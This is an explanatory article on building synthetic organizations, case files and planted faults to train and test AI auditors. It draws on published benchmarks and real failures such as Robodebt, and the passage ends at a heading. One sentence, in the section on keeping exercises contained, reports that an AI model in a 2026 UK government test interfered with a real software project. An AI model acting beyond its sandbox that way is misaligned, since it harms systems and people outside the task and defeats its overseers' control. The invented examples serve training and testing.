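# Synthetic deployment scenarios for rehearsing AI governance failures

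## What is a synthetic deployment scenario?

A synthetic deployment scenario is an invented organization that uses an AI system, together with the documents and records an auditor or overseer would examine, such as written procedures, logs and files on individual decisions. Its designers write faults into the way the organization runs the system. People then work through the material to learn what such faults look like or to test whether existing checks would catch them before anyone is harmed. Hospitals, armed forces and bank supervisors have used invented cases for far longer than AI auditors have.

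A simple example is the Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a set of three one-hour exercises for businesses. In one, a customer chatbot begins to give misleading information. In another, a grant application drafted with generative AI contains inaccurate citations. The remaining exercise, "The Invisible Shortlist", concerns a recruitment screening tool that raises worries about fairness, transparency and discrimination. (The centre generated the ideas for all three with some help from AI.)

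Three to five people take part, including a facilitator, and they can be staff, executives, board members or a mixture. They read the centre's list of essential AI practices beforehand but first see the scenario on the day, when they receive a printed briefing and a discussion guide. After a ten-minute introduction and ten minutes of initial discussion, the facilitator spends half an hour introducing *injects*, new pieces of information that force a decision. The group discusses who is accountable for a hiring decision supported by AI, how the company would notice bias, where human judgement enters, how to involve applicants and staff representatives, and what controls apply to the vendor's product.

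The facilitator steers the discussion away from how the AI works and presses for specifics. Someone who answers "we would check the policy" has to say which policy, who owns it and where the company records it. This is probably the most useful technique in the guide, because it replaces a vague assurance with a claim that can be checked. In the last ten minutes, the group writes down up to three priority governance issues and one to three actions it could realistically make progress on in the next few months.

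### The parts of a scenario

A discussion like this needs a story, some prompts and a few injects. An exercise for practising audits needs many more documents. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what firms need to see when they check an AI system for a client, which the industry calls assurance. The list includes the limits of the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing the system, and documents describing how the organization manages it. A full scenario supplies fictional versions of much of this.

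Suppose a trainer invents a freight company that screens job applicants with AI. The *organization profile* gives the company's size, departments and software vendor, and the names of the people in charge. In the description of the *AI system*, the tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and forwards those above 60 to a recruiter. A *standard operating procedure*, or SOP, is a written instruction for a recurring task. Here it requires recruiters to reread one in ten of the rejected applications every week and log the result. The *case records* contain a score, a recruiter's note and an outcome for each applicant.

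The trainer writes a *planted fault*, a deliberate defect, into these papers. For example, the rereading log from March onward might contain only applications that the tool had accepted. The log is full and the weekly count is right, so a reader who checks only that the rereading took place will see nothing wrong. The *answer key* lists the fault, the files that reveal it, and what a participant has to notice to earn credit. An inject might be a letter from a rejected applicant's lawyer that arrives halfway through the exercise, so the company has to decide whether to keep using the tool while it investigates.

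The faults that matter here are *governance failures*, which are breakdowns in the rules, roles or checks around an AI system that let harm occur or continue, whether or not the model itself malfunctions. For a real case, Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, the researchers' own account of their study of one vendor's hiring algorithms, describes significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants, whom the algorithms recommended at markedly lower rates than others. According to Fortune (2026), 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications went to positions with discriminatory outcomes. But the researchers also found that pooling positions into occupation groups hid the effect.

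To see how that can happen, suppose the freight company is filling two kinds of job, and each has 200 applicants from a majority group and 50 from a minority group.

| Job | Majority applicants passed | Minority applicants passed |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 100 of 200 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Warehouse | 60 of 200 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Both together | 160 of 400 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

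A compliance officer who receives only the bottom row sees perfect equality, however carefully they read it. The failure is in what the company chose to report to the person responsible for fairness. A better model might make that failure matter less, but would not fix it.

An *oversight design* is the arrangement of reviewers, powers, information and escalation routes through which an organization tries to catch and correct an AI system's errors. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in recruitment* (2026) contains a simple one. When a government agency uses AI to shortlist candidates, the selection panel can review a random sample of applications to see whether it agrees with the tool. The commission wants the sample to be large enough to give the panel real assurance. If the tool wrongly rejects 2% of all applicants, a random sample of 50 applications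 will contain none of those errors about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). With a sample of 150, the figure drops to about 5%. The panel also has to recognize an error in the sample, and somebody needs the power to reopen the shortlist. An agency can calculate how large the sample should be, but it has to test the process to find out whether a busy panel would spot a bad rejection.

### Teaching, testing and exploring

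People build scenarios for three purposes. The first is to teach people such as auditors or managers to do better in their real work. The second is to test an oversight design, in which individuals' skill matters only as part of the whole arrangement. The third is to explore what a policy would do, by showing a proposed rule to people who would have to live under it and watching how they respond.

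Material that suits one of these purposes can be bad for another. For a class, the trainer would put faults in perhaps one in five of the freight company's files, because a trainee who meets only one fault in a day gets little practice. The trainer would also give hints, stop to explain, and keep the consequences of mistakes small. The National AI Centre, for example, asks facilitators to set a "no-blame environment" and to make sure participants understand that the session is about learning, not assessment.

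All of this spoils a test. A reviewer who has worked out that every fifth file is faulty will read more suspiciously than any recruiter does through an ordinary week, when perhaps one file in two hundred is bad. (The share of real cases that contain a given fault is its *base rate*.) Reviewers at work also have no instructor to help them. So a good test should have rare faults, a normal workload and, ideally, reviewers who don't know that any of the files are fictional. It would make a dreary lesson, since most participants would find nothing until someone told them afterwards what they had missed.

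To explore a policy, players need the freedom to depart from the script. If a government considered requiring a human to review every rejection an AI system makes, the freight company might respond by having its tool rank all applicants without rejecting any, and recruiters would read from the top until they filled the job. An answer key would include that response only if the designers had already thought of it, in which case they would have little need for the exercise. But this freedom also makes sessions hard to compare, which is a serious drawback when measuring whether one oversight design catches more errors than another.

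The Australian exercises fall somewhat awkwardly between teaching and testing. The centre hopes teams will test how their organization would respond in practice, and it tells facilitators to leave the core scenario alone and use the injects as written, which gives the sessions some uniformity. But it also tells them that the exercises are meant to bring out trade-offs and gaps, with no single correct outcome, so a team cannot pass or fail. A team that discovers nobody is responsible for its recruitment policy has found a real weakness, but failing to find one in an hour doesn't show that the organization has none.

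That asymmetry applies well beyond tabletop exercises. An organization might claim that an exercise taught its staff something, that it exposed a weakness, or that a good result shows the organization to be safe, and each claim needs its own evidence. Later performance on real cases would support the claim about teaching. A single planted fault that goes undetected under realistic conditions can establish a weakness. Safety is much harder to show, because catching a planted fault, such as the freight company's doctored log, is little evidence that the organization would catch real ones unless the planted faults resemble the real ones in kind, difficulty and frequency.

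### Forms of exercise

The same invented company can appear in several kinds of exercise, which differ in who knows the scenario is fictional and what the organizers can observe.

| Form | Who knows the case is fictional | What the organizers observe | What counts as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise: a guided discussion of an unfolding crisis | Everyone | What participants say they would do | Gaps in rules and responsibilities, and the actions the group agrees on |
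| Wargame: opposing or competing players whose decisions change what happens next | Everyone | The players' moves, and their reactions to one another | Strategies, reactions and side effects that the designers had not foreseen |
| In situ simulation: a simulated case in the real workplace, with its usual staff and equipment | Usually everyone, though organizers may start it without warning | What staff actually do, and how long it takes | Errors, delays and obstacles in the workplace itself |
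| Covert test: an invented applicant or case among real ones | The testers, and perhaps a few managers | How the overseer handles the case | Whether the overseer catches the fault or lets it through |
| Stress test: a calculation or trial of how an institution would fare under a specified severe scenario | Everyone | The effect on a chosen measure, such as a bank's capital | Whether the measure stays above a set threshold |

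Asking people what they do can give different results from watching them do it. In a tabletop discussion, the freight company's recruiters will explain that they reread one rejected application in ten, and they may sincerely believe it. An observer at their desks could check whether they do. A covert tester could submit an excellent application that the tool is certain to reject and see whether anyone reverses the decision. A stress test would measure something cruder, such as how long the backlog would get if the tool wrongly rejected a thousand people in a week and all of them appealed to the same two reviewers.

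Discussion exercises are easy to organize, though, and can include people who couldn't be tested covertly, such as board members deciding what they would do in a crisis. Governments use them too. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a US federal tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia.

### The demand for auditors, and how they train

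Governments and companies now want more AI auditors, and soon. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The pledges are voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

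Auditing the developer of a powerful model is a different job from auditing a freight company that has bought a screening tool, but there is demand for both. The UK government counted more than 520 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024, and estimates that the sector employs about 12,500 people.

Practice material is hard to get because real audit files are confidential. The UK government reports that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need even from their own clients. Some clients worry about commercial secrets, while others put delivery first, don't appreciate the risks their systems pose, or fear sharing too much because nobody has told them what an auditor requires. A trainer has a weaker claim to these files than an auditor does, and organizations voluntarily publish few compliance documents. An invented file avoids these access problems, and, unlike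 with a real file, someone already knows where at least some of the faults are.

Trainee AI auditors seem to learn mostly on the job rather than from invented files. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance providers rely on in-house training because practical courses are lacking and relevant training is expensive. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, one practitioner says, "There's no university course for this." A British consortium began work in 2026 on a code of ethics and a skills framework, with auditing likely to be the first candidate for professional certification. When the consortium launched, the trade association techUK wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the field had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards.

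ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, offers a certificate in AI audit. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 90 questions in three areas: governance and risk (33%), AI operations (46%), and auditing tools and techniques (21%). The questions are multiple choice and candidates have two and a half hours, according to Digicomp's *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)*. An average of 100 seconds per question is enough to test whether a candidate knows how sampling works, but far too little to search a few hundred case records for a log that samples from the wrong set of cases. ISACA's official preparation course consists of about eleven hours of video, text and interactive elements. Neither the exam outline nor the course description mentions an invented case file, though candidates may still see one.

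Other courses come closer. Learning Tree's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification* is a two-day class for the same certificate with case studies and group activities. BSI, the British standards body, runs a five-day course for lead auditors on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organization manages its AI. Mekdam Edutech's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* teaches auditing against the same standard with case studies, essay exercises and quizzes, some of them built around scenarios and designed to match the format of the certification exam. Such case studies may be real or made up. They can also be as short as a page, which is enough to illustrate a fault but too little for the trainee to practice finding it.

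The clearest use of invented material is in neighbouring work, where auditors themselves use AI. The *AI-enabled internal audit certificate program* from the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, includes hands-on labs and final projects with synthetic data. *Case Study 2* (2026), published by CCAB, a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, puts the reader in the role of a partner in a mid-sized accounting firm that has just bought an AI audit platform. This is a minimal synthetic deployment scenario, since it has an invented organization with an AI system, but it is about an auditor's reliance on AI rather than the audit of another organization's AI.

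## How are an invented organization and its records built?

Building records that an auditor can search for two days takes far longer than writing a one-page case study, because hundreds of documents have to agree with one another except where the designer has planted a fault. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents carry out financial audits, using six fictional companies with an average of 179 files each. Auditors contributed a little over 1,100 hours, or about an hour per file, although part of that time went into scoring and the software that generates the files.

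Suppose a trainer wants something similar for AI governance, with 200 case files from Eastmere, a fictional benefits agency whose AI model ranks claims for fraud review. It makes sense to decide first what the exercise is for, then what has gone wrong and why, then the agency's rules and the facts of each case, and to write the files last. If the trainer starts by asking a language model for 200 realistic files, the files will probably contradict each other, and the trainer will then have to work out which contradictions matter.

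### The question and the fault

A scenario about Eastmere works better when it is built around a specific question, such as whether an auditor with two days and full access to the records would discover that officers stop people's payments without reading their files. That question settles who takes part, how long they have and what counts as finding the problem. "Is Eastmere's AI well governed?" is too broad, because every document in the agency bears on it. The specific question also saves work, because nobody needs the model's source code to answer it. The scenario's writers can leave the code out by having Eastmere buy its model from a vendor that doesn't share it.

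Whichever governance failure the trainer picks needs a cause and has to leave traces. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) developed a useful method for this in *AIReg-Bench*, which tests how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of fictional documentation in three stages. The model first invented an AI system, such as one that scores loan applicants. It then wrote a "compliance profile", a short plan for whether and how the system would breach one article of the act. Finally, it wrote the excerpt, with an instruction to show any breach through the facts without stating it.

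For each breach, the prompt requires a quotation from the law, a specific standard that experts would use to check compliance, a precise account of how the system falls short, and an explanation of why the shortfall is realistic yet subtle. This detail mattered, because the short prompts that Marino and colleagues tried early on produced violations that were "exceedingly obvious, superficial, and unrealistic".

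The recipe carries over to Eastmere quite easily. The rule is the agency's own instruction to read a claimant's whole file before suspending a payment. An expert would check it by comparing the time an officer spent with the length of the file, and by looking for mention of the file's contents in the officer's note. Eastmere falls short because its officers don't have enough hours, so they suspend one claim in ten within seconds. The trainer should ignore the prompt's ban on violations that consist only of lies or gaps in the documentation. The ban is reasonable for a benchmark about AI systems, but for an auditor, a false declaration in the paperwork may be the first visible sign of a governance failure.

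### The agency and its hours

Every fortnight, Eastmere's model scores 4,000 claims from 0 to 100. The 200 highest-scoring claims go to four officers, who can release or suspend each payment. The officers also answer the phones, so each has two hours a day for fraud review, or 80 hours between them over ten working days. A proper review takes 26 minutes on average, so 200 would take almost 87 hours.

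The officers review 180 files properly, which takes 78 of their 80 hours. The other 20 are the faulty files, and the officers suspend those claims after a glance at the score. Their manager receives a report showing that the team completed all 200 reviews on time.

An auditor could find the problem with simple arithmetic on the staffing plan, before opening any files. This makes it a good planted fault, since real failures tend to show up in more than one place. The shortfall also gives the auditor something to recommend besides following the procedure, which the officers can't do when they are almost seven hours short.

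Putting faults in 10% of the files makes a class productive. A participant's score on those 200 files is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how common such faults are in real agencies.

### Work as written and work as done

The next documents to write are the standard operating procedures. Eastmere's SOP for fraud review should read like one an agency would issue, with a version number, an owner and some unnecessary paragraphs. The key sentence requires the officer to read the complete claim file, including all correspondence, and record the reasons for the decision before suspending a payment. The officer then signs a declaration that the review took place.

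The case files contain 200 signed declarations. The system log, which the IT department keeps separately, contains the time each file was open. Here is part of one officer's morning, with the notes from the case files alongside:

| Claim | Pages in file | Time open | Decision | Officer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 38 | 27 min 21 s | Release | Extra income is a one-off redundancy payment, see letter on p. 22 |
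| 0413 | 46 | 14 s | Suspend | Full file reviewed |
| 0414 | 29 | 11 s | Suspend | Full file reviewed |
| 0415 | 4 | 1 min 22 s | Close | Duplicate of 0398 |

The officer would have had to read more than three pages a second to get through the file for claim 0413. Page 31 is a letter from the claimant's employer explaining that the jump in income was back pay, so the suspension was wrong as well as hasty. An auditor who asks only for the case files will see a signature and a tidy note.

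Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, distinguishes between work as procedure writers imagine it and work as people actually do it. He considers the gap normal because no procedure anticipates every situation and staff have to adapt. The habits that occasionally contribute to an accident are often the same ones that get ordinary work done.

The trainer therefore needs a private second version of the SOP that describes what Eastmere's officers actually do at each step, and some of the differences should be harmless. For example, the official procedure might tell officers to read the file and then phone the claimant, while experienced officers phone first because they learn from a two-minute call which pages to read most carefully. An auditor who lists this next to the 14-second review as two breaches of the same SOP has compared the documents correctly but failed to distinguish a harmless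 departure from a harmful one. If every departure from procedure in the exercise caused harm, participants would conclude that an organization is safe whenever its staff follow the rules.

### Facts before prose

Before anyone writes a sentence, the trainer fills in a row of facts for each claim: the claimant's circumstances, the model's score, the officer, the opening and closing times, the decision, and any document the officer overlooked. Drawing each fact at random from its own list produces contradictions, such as a review by an officer who was on holiday that week.

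Huang and colleagues solve the problem with a graph in which some values determine others. In their simplest example, the designer chooses an industry, which sets the ranges from which a program draws the company's annual revenue and the share of it spent on wages. Multiplying the two gives the wage bill. The full graph has around 250 values and 1,000 links between them. If the program produces an impossible value, such as a negative month-end balance, automated tests can make it draw again. Eastmere needs a much smaller version. The type of claim would influence the claimant's income, the income would influence the fraud score, and the program would calculate each closing time from the opening time and the length of the review. It would also reject any set of reviews that totaled more than 80 hours.

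The ranges have to come from somewhere. A trainer can guess them or look for published statistics, but the best source is real files, which are confidential. Huang and colleagues extracted figures from real audits and released only summary statistics, with random noise added to satisfy a condition called *differential privacy*. Let D and D′ be two collections of audits that are identical except that one of them contains one extra audit. If M is the noisy procedure that produces the statistics, then for any set S of possible results

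Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In their case ε is about 3.65 and δ is 0.00001. Since e^3.65 is about 38, including one client's audit can make a given result at most 38 times as likely, plus a negligible amount. This worst-case limit is fairly loose, but it holds whatever else an attacker knows, which can't be guaranteed by only deleting names from a file.

Huang and colleagues judged that the private statistics gave them a better starting point than figures from a language model or public sources, and that auditors therefore had fewer implausible values to correct, but they did not measure the difference. A benefits agency might well agree to release similar summary statistics, such as the spread of review times, even though it would never release case files.

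### From facts to case files

A language model can now turn each row of facts into letters, notes and forms. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, released what they believe is the first public collection of fictional welfare case notes that follow clients over time. It contains 3,137 notes about 87 fictional clients, modelled on about 63,000 real notes from a US agency that helps people with housing. A model running on the researchers' own machines converted each real note, with the names removed, into a record with 40 possible fields. The researchers measured how often each value occurred and how clients' situations changed from one note to the next, and sampled fictional histories from those patterns. GPT-5.2 then wrote the notes from the fictional facts and the client's earlier notes, with a few redacted real notes as examples of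 style.

Their published sample shows that the method can produce a believable record with unintended errors. The note describes an irritable, unemployed client with worsening anxiety. The underlying facts list the visit as an intake, which is normally a first appointment, but the note describes a follow-up to an earlier visit. The note also mentions an appointment on "Tuesday 05/28", but 28 May 2025 was a Wednesday. A careful auditor could reasonably report both errors, though nobody planted them.

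Lin and colleagues used another language model to compare the notes with the facts behind them, and found that the notes contradicted 3.8% of the facts. If each of Eastmere's 200 files contained 15 facts, the same rate would produce about 114 accidental contradictions alongside the 20 planted faults. But nearly all the contradictions in the corpus concerned the type or location of a visit. For more concrete facts, such as a client's housing or the services provided, the rate was below 0.5%, which would mean fewer than 15 accidental contradictions at Eastmere, still uncomfortably close to the number of planted faults.

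Omissions could do more damage. The checking model could find only about 92% of the notes' concrete facts in the generated text. If GPT-5.2 left out the employer's letter from claim 0413, the file would lack the evidence that the suspension was wrong, and an auditor who looked for it would fail through no fault of their own. With about 8% of facts missing, the trainer could expect to lose the decisive document from one or two of the 20 faulty files, so somebody has to check all 20.

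### Gaps and stereotypes

A collection of files may give a distorted picture of an agency's work even when each file is internally sound. Lin and colleagues tested their collection by training a simple classifier on the fictional notes to identify a client's main need, then trying it on real notes. It achieved 83% of the score of a classifier trained on real notes, compared with 51% for a classifier trained on notes that GPT-5.2 had written from one-line prompts.

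The first classifier learned from 1,895 notes and the second from only 162. When both learned from 162, the figures were 56% and 51%, so most of the original gap came from the amount of material. The comparison is therefore weaker support for putting facts before prose than it first appears. A better argument for starting with facts is that the trainer then knows what each file is supposed to contain.

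The fictional clients were also too similar to one another. Lin and colleagues measured how close a real client's history typically is to that of the nearest other real client, and counted a real client as covered if a fictional client's history was about that close to theirs. The 54 fictional clients with more than one note covered 4.3% of the real ones. A random sample of 54 real clients covered 18.6% of the rest, so sample size explains only part of the low coverage. Unusual histories were the most likely to be missing. At a benefits agency, these might include a person who moves in and out of work every few weeks, whose income a fraud model would flag as suspicious and whose file an officer most needs to read.

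Some kinds of information were also scarcer in the fictional notes. A next step appeared in 42% of real notes and 16% of fictional ones. Contact with outside parties, such as a landlord or a hospital, appeared in 42% of real notes and 7% of fictional ones. An auditor using these notes to practise checking whether staff followed up would find gaps nearly everywhere, most of them created by the generator. Anyone who wanted to plant missing follow-up as a fault would first have to add a normal amount of follow-up to the notes.

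Language models can also introduce demographic bias when they invent people. In 2024, Zack and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that GPT-4 exaggerated real demographic differences in disease when it wrote clinical vignettes, so its patients tended to be stereotypes. The problem is not limited to GPT-4, which is now an old model. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ducel and colleagues in which language models writing clinical cases in French produced too many male patients when the prompt didn't specify sex. Lin and colleagues couldn't check their own corpus for bias by race, gender or age, because the agency's client data did not record these attributes.

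At Eastmere, a model that has to invent a claimant with a high fraud score may give the claimant a particular nationality or family situation. Participants could then absorb the stereotype or use it as a shortcut to the faulty files. The trainer can avoid this by setting personal characteristics along with the other facts. If 40% of the claimants are single parents, about 8 of the 20 faulty files and 72 of the other 180 should involve single parents. If the planted fault is itself discrimination, however, the trainer has to create the imbalance deliberately and should record its size in the answer key.

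### Mess and false leads

Real files are untidy. Lin and colleagues asked eight social workers to judge whether each of three notes was real or generated, and several explained their answers by saying that AI writing is too polished. One said that busy caseworkers leave out apostrophes. Seven of the eight identified a 152-word note as generated, and seven recognized the real one, but seven also mistook a 73-word generated note for a real one. Models apparently write with less polish when notes are short and clipped.

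So Eastmere's files need abbreviations, a few typing errors, an upside-down scanned page and a letter that belongs to somebody else. But these details could reveal the answers. In the log above, only the two rushed reviews have the note "Full file reviewed". If that note appeared only in faulty files, a participant could find all 20 with a text search and learn nothing about oversight. Some properly reviewed files should therefore have the same note, and a few rushed ones should have a longer note copied from another claim.

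A trainer can test for such giveaways. Lin and colleagues found that a classifier using only 16 surface features, such as length and punctuation, could separate generated notes from real ones with a score of 0.822, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier should score close to 0.5 when separating Eastmere's faulty files from its sound ones. With only 20 faulty files the result will be noisy, so it also helps to have a colleague look for giveaways.

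Unlike ordinary mess, false leads test whether participants can clear someone as well as accuse them. In claim 0415, for example, the officer closed the file in 82 seconds, which was enough time because it is only four pages long and duplicates another claim. An auditor who sorts the log by time and reports everything under two minutes will catch all 20 faults but also wrongly accuse this officer. Another false lead might be an angry complaint from a claimant whose payment the agency was right to suspend.

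### The answer key

A generated document can differ from what its designer intended, so the list of planted faults may not be a reliable answer key. In an example published by Marino and colleagues, the planned flaw was that a traffic-safety system had been trained mainly on data about wealthy districts and so underestimated hazards elsewhere. GPT-4.1 mini included the flaw in the documentation but added an assessment of the bias, a partial correction and warnings to users, which made the company look more responsible. Three legal experts rated the probability that the system complied with the law at 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, so the planned violation had become a borderline case.

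For this reason, Marino and colleagues use the plan only to steer the model and take their answers from the experts. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers scored the excerpts for compliance and plausibility, with three scoring each excerpt. The median plausibility score was 4 out of 5, so the excerpts were mostly convincing. The experts agreed only partly about compliance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It was 0.651, so the experts disagreed about 35% as much as they would have if they had scored at random. Much of the disagreement came from one strict scorer and one lenient scorer, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them.

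Three experts gave one excerpt, about risk management in a credit-scoring system, scores of 1, 5 and 5. In an answer key based on the median, 5, the system would very probably comply with the law, and a trainee who agreed with the first expert would be as far from the correct answer as the scale allows. That expert may have misread the excerpt, or may have noticed a flaw that the other two missed, in which case the trainees who read most carefully would lose marks. The mean, 3.67, is no better, since none of the three held that view. A larger panel would give a more stable median but wouldn't settle who was right, especially as courts had not yet interpreted the act when the experts scored the excerpts.

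A trainer can avoid much of this trouble by separating facts from judgements. The Eastmere key for claim 0413 would record that the file has 46 pages, that it was open for 14 seconds, that the officer declared a full review, and that page 31 explains the income. Anyone can verify these facts, and a participant earns credit by connecting them. A separate entry covers the cause, which a participant has to work out by comparing the staffing plan with the number of reviews. It is better to leave for discussion whether Eastmere has broken a legal duty to provide human oversight, or to mark answers on the quality of their reasoning. The key should also list the false leads, with the evidence that rules out each one.

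Huang and colleagues were similarly cautious. At least one licensed auditor completed or reviewed every worksheet, and an auditor with more than ten years' experience settled disagreements and corrected errors. The team graded an average of ten points per worksheet and did not grade any part that missing or inconsistent documents might have affected. They acknowledge that a worksheet can therefore pass with errors in the ungraded parts.

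### Practitioners check the files

At least two people who do the job should work through the material without the answer key before any participant sees it. If they find a fault that isn't in the key, the trainer can either remove it from the material or add it to the key. If they all miss a planted fault, the clue may be missing or the fault may be difficult, and the trainer can only find out which by talking to them.

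Practitioners notice errors that a designer with general knowledge of the field would miss. In the housing corpus, they spotted a referral to a rehousing programme that had skipped the usual entry process, and a client who dealt with identity papers in the middle of an acute crisis. All eight social workers considered the list of facts behind the notes adequate for their own setting, and seven preferred the set of notes with more facts to a briefer one. All eight endorsed using such notes to train staff, but none endorsed using them in work with real clients. Eight people are too few to represent a profession, and some had links to the agency that supplied the real notes, but their answers were clear about the uses relevant here.

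However, Huang and colleagues found that without consulting confidential documents, auditors and financial experts couldn't always tell whether a detailed figure was realistic, such as the share of raw material that a mid-sized manufacturer wastes. Similarly, a benefits officer who knows at once that a letter sounds wrong may have no idea whether colleagues elsewhere open one file in ten for less than a minute, or one in a thousand. For figures like that, aggregate statistics from real agencies are more reliable than anybody's impression.

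### Keeping the exercise out of the real world

Convincing fictional records are hazardous because someone may mistake them for real ones, as has happened with simulated medical products. In *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients*, Robyn, Hunter and colleagues describe an investigation by US health authorities into a non-sterile saline solution made for trainees to practise on mannequins. In 2014 and early 2015, 43 outpatient clinics in 23 states bought it without realizing it was a training product. At two of the New York clinics, the ordering system had shown the usual saline as unavailable and prompted staff to choose an alternative.

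Ten facilities may have given the fluid to a total of 45 patients, and nobody knows how many people received it nationwide. The investigators had reports of adverse events in 25 people, 11 of whom went to hospital. Two patients died, although it is not known whether the saline was responsible. The bag was labelled "PRACTI-0.9% Sodium Chloride". A line at the bottom, in letters less than two millimetres high, mentioned clinical simulation, but nothing on the label warned against using the fluid on people.

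Eastmere's label has to be much harder to miss and has to stay with the material when files get separated. "FICTIONAL: TRAINING EXERCISE" should appear on every page, in every file name and in a field of every database record, because a participant may forward a single letter or copy a few rows into a spreadsheet. The agency's name shouldn't resemble that of a real one. If a test depends on reviewers not knowing which cases are invented, those cases can't carry a visible label. Someone outside the review team then needs a complete list of them, and the payment system needs to block payments on them automatically.

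Labels help only people who read them, so the material should also be unable to reach real systems. Huang and colleagues run their AI agents in a container with no network access. This is sensible for any exercise with AI participants, because a model in a UK government test in 2026 interfered with a real software project. Eastmere's claim numbers should have a format that real benefits systems reject, and its phone numbers and email addresses should lead nowhere. Real data must also stay out of the fiction. Lin and colleagues searched their 3,137 notes for ten-word sequences that also occurred in the real ones. Of about 210,000 sequences, 13 matched, and all were stock phrases such as those for recording a voicemail.

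A drill run alongside live operations can be mistaken for a real emergency, as happened in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started a drill by playing a recorded message. According to Connecticut Public (2018), the recording departed from standard procedure by including the words "This is not a drill" as well as "Exercise, Exercise, Exercise". An officer on the day shift took it for a real warning and sent a false missile alert to the public.

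The other staff understood that it was an exercise. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the agency had no procedure to stop one person from issuing a live alert by mistake, and requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented this one. The day supervisor, who had misunderstood the plan, wasn't in the room. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found that people realized the mistake very quickly, but it took 38 minutes to issue a correction, for which the agency also had no standard procedure. The FCC later recommended running tests in a closed environment and, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), avoiding the phrase "this is not a drill" during practice.

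An exercise therefore needs a written stop rule before it begins. For Eastmere, the rule could be that everything halts if an invented claim appears in a real queue, if a participant contacts a real authority about the case, or if anyone is unsure whether something is part of the exercise. Any participant should be able to call the halt, using an agreed phrase that has no other meaning in the scenario. One named person then confirms that work has stopped, traces any leaked material and sends a correction. The trainer drafts this correction in advance and lists contact details for everyone who might need it.

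## Which governance failures can be written into a scenario?

We can judge whether invented files like Eastmere's contain the right things by asking what an auditor with the files from a real failure would have noticed. Three government benefit systems suit this well, because inquiries, auditors and courts have documented who knew what and when. None relied on advanced AI, and a US federal judge described Michigan's as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". They are still relevant because most of what went wrong lay in the rules and checks around the software, which are also necessary with a more capable model.

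### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved, explains the method. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year. If the average was higher than what the person had declared for a fortnight on benefits, they had to show that the declaration was right. The agency demanded money back from anyone who couldn't.

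Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and truthfully declares no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, or $13,000 altogether. The only error is the assumption that earnings were steady, so testing the software for bugs would not have helped.

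Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal difficulty. The commission found that a manager in the separate department that ran the scheme had intentionally misled Social Services officials during its preparation.

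The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began looking into the scheme in early 2017. According to a public inquiry whose findings the National Anti-Corruption Commission later recounted, Social Services officials did not mention the 2014 advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff. When the Ombudsman's office later asked for legal advice, the department sent the 2014 advice along with newer, incorrect advice that a lawyer had written under pressure. A covering explanation falsely described the 2014 advice as concerning a different proposal. Officials withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have exposed the falsehood. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that four of the six people it investigated had not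 acted corruptly.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists the appeals tribunal and the information commissioner among the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. Tribunal members ruled against income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued anyway until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke the law.

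Money and haste partly explain this. Officials expected savings of about A$1 billion. One assistant director objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", as Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A colleague shared her reservations but felt time pressure to advance the proposal. Other staff told the inquiry that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left.

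### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

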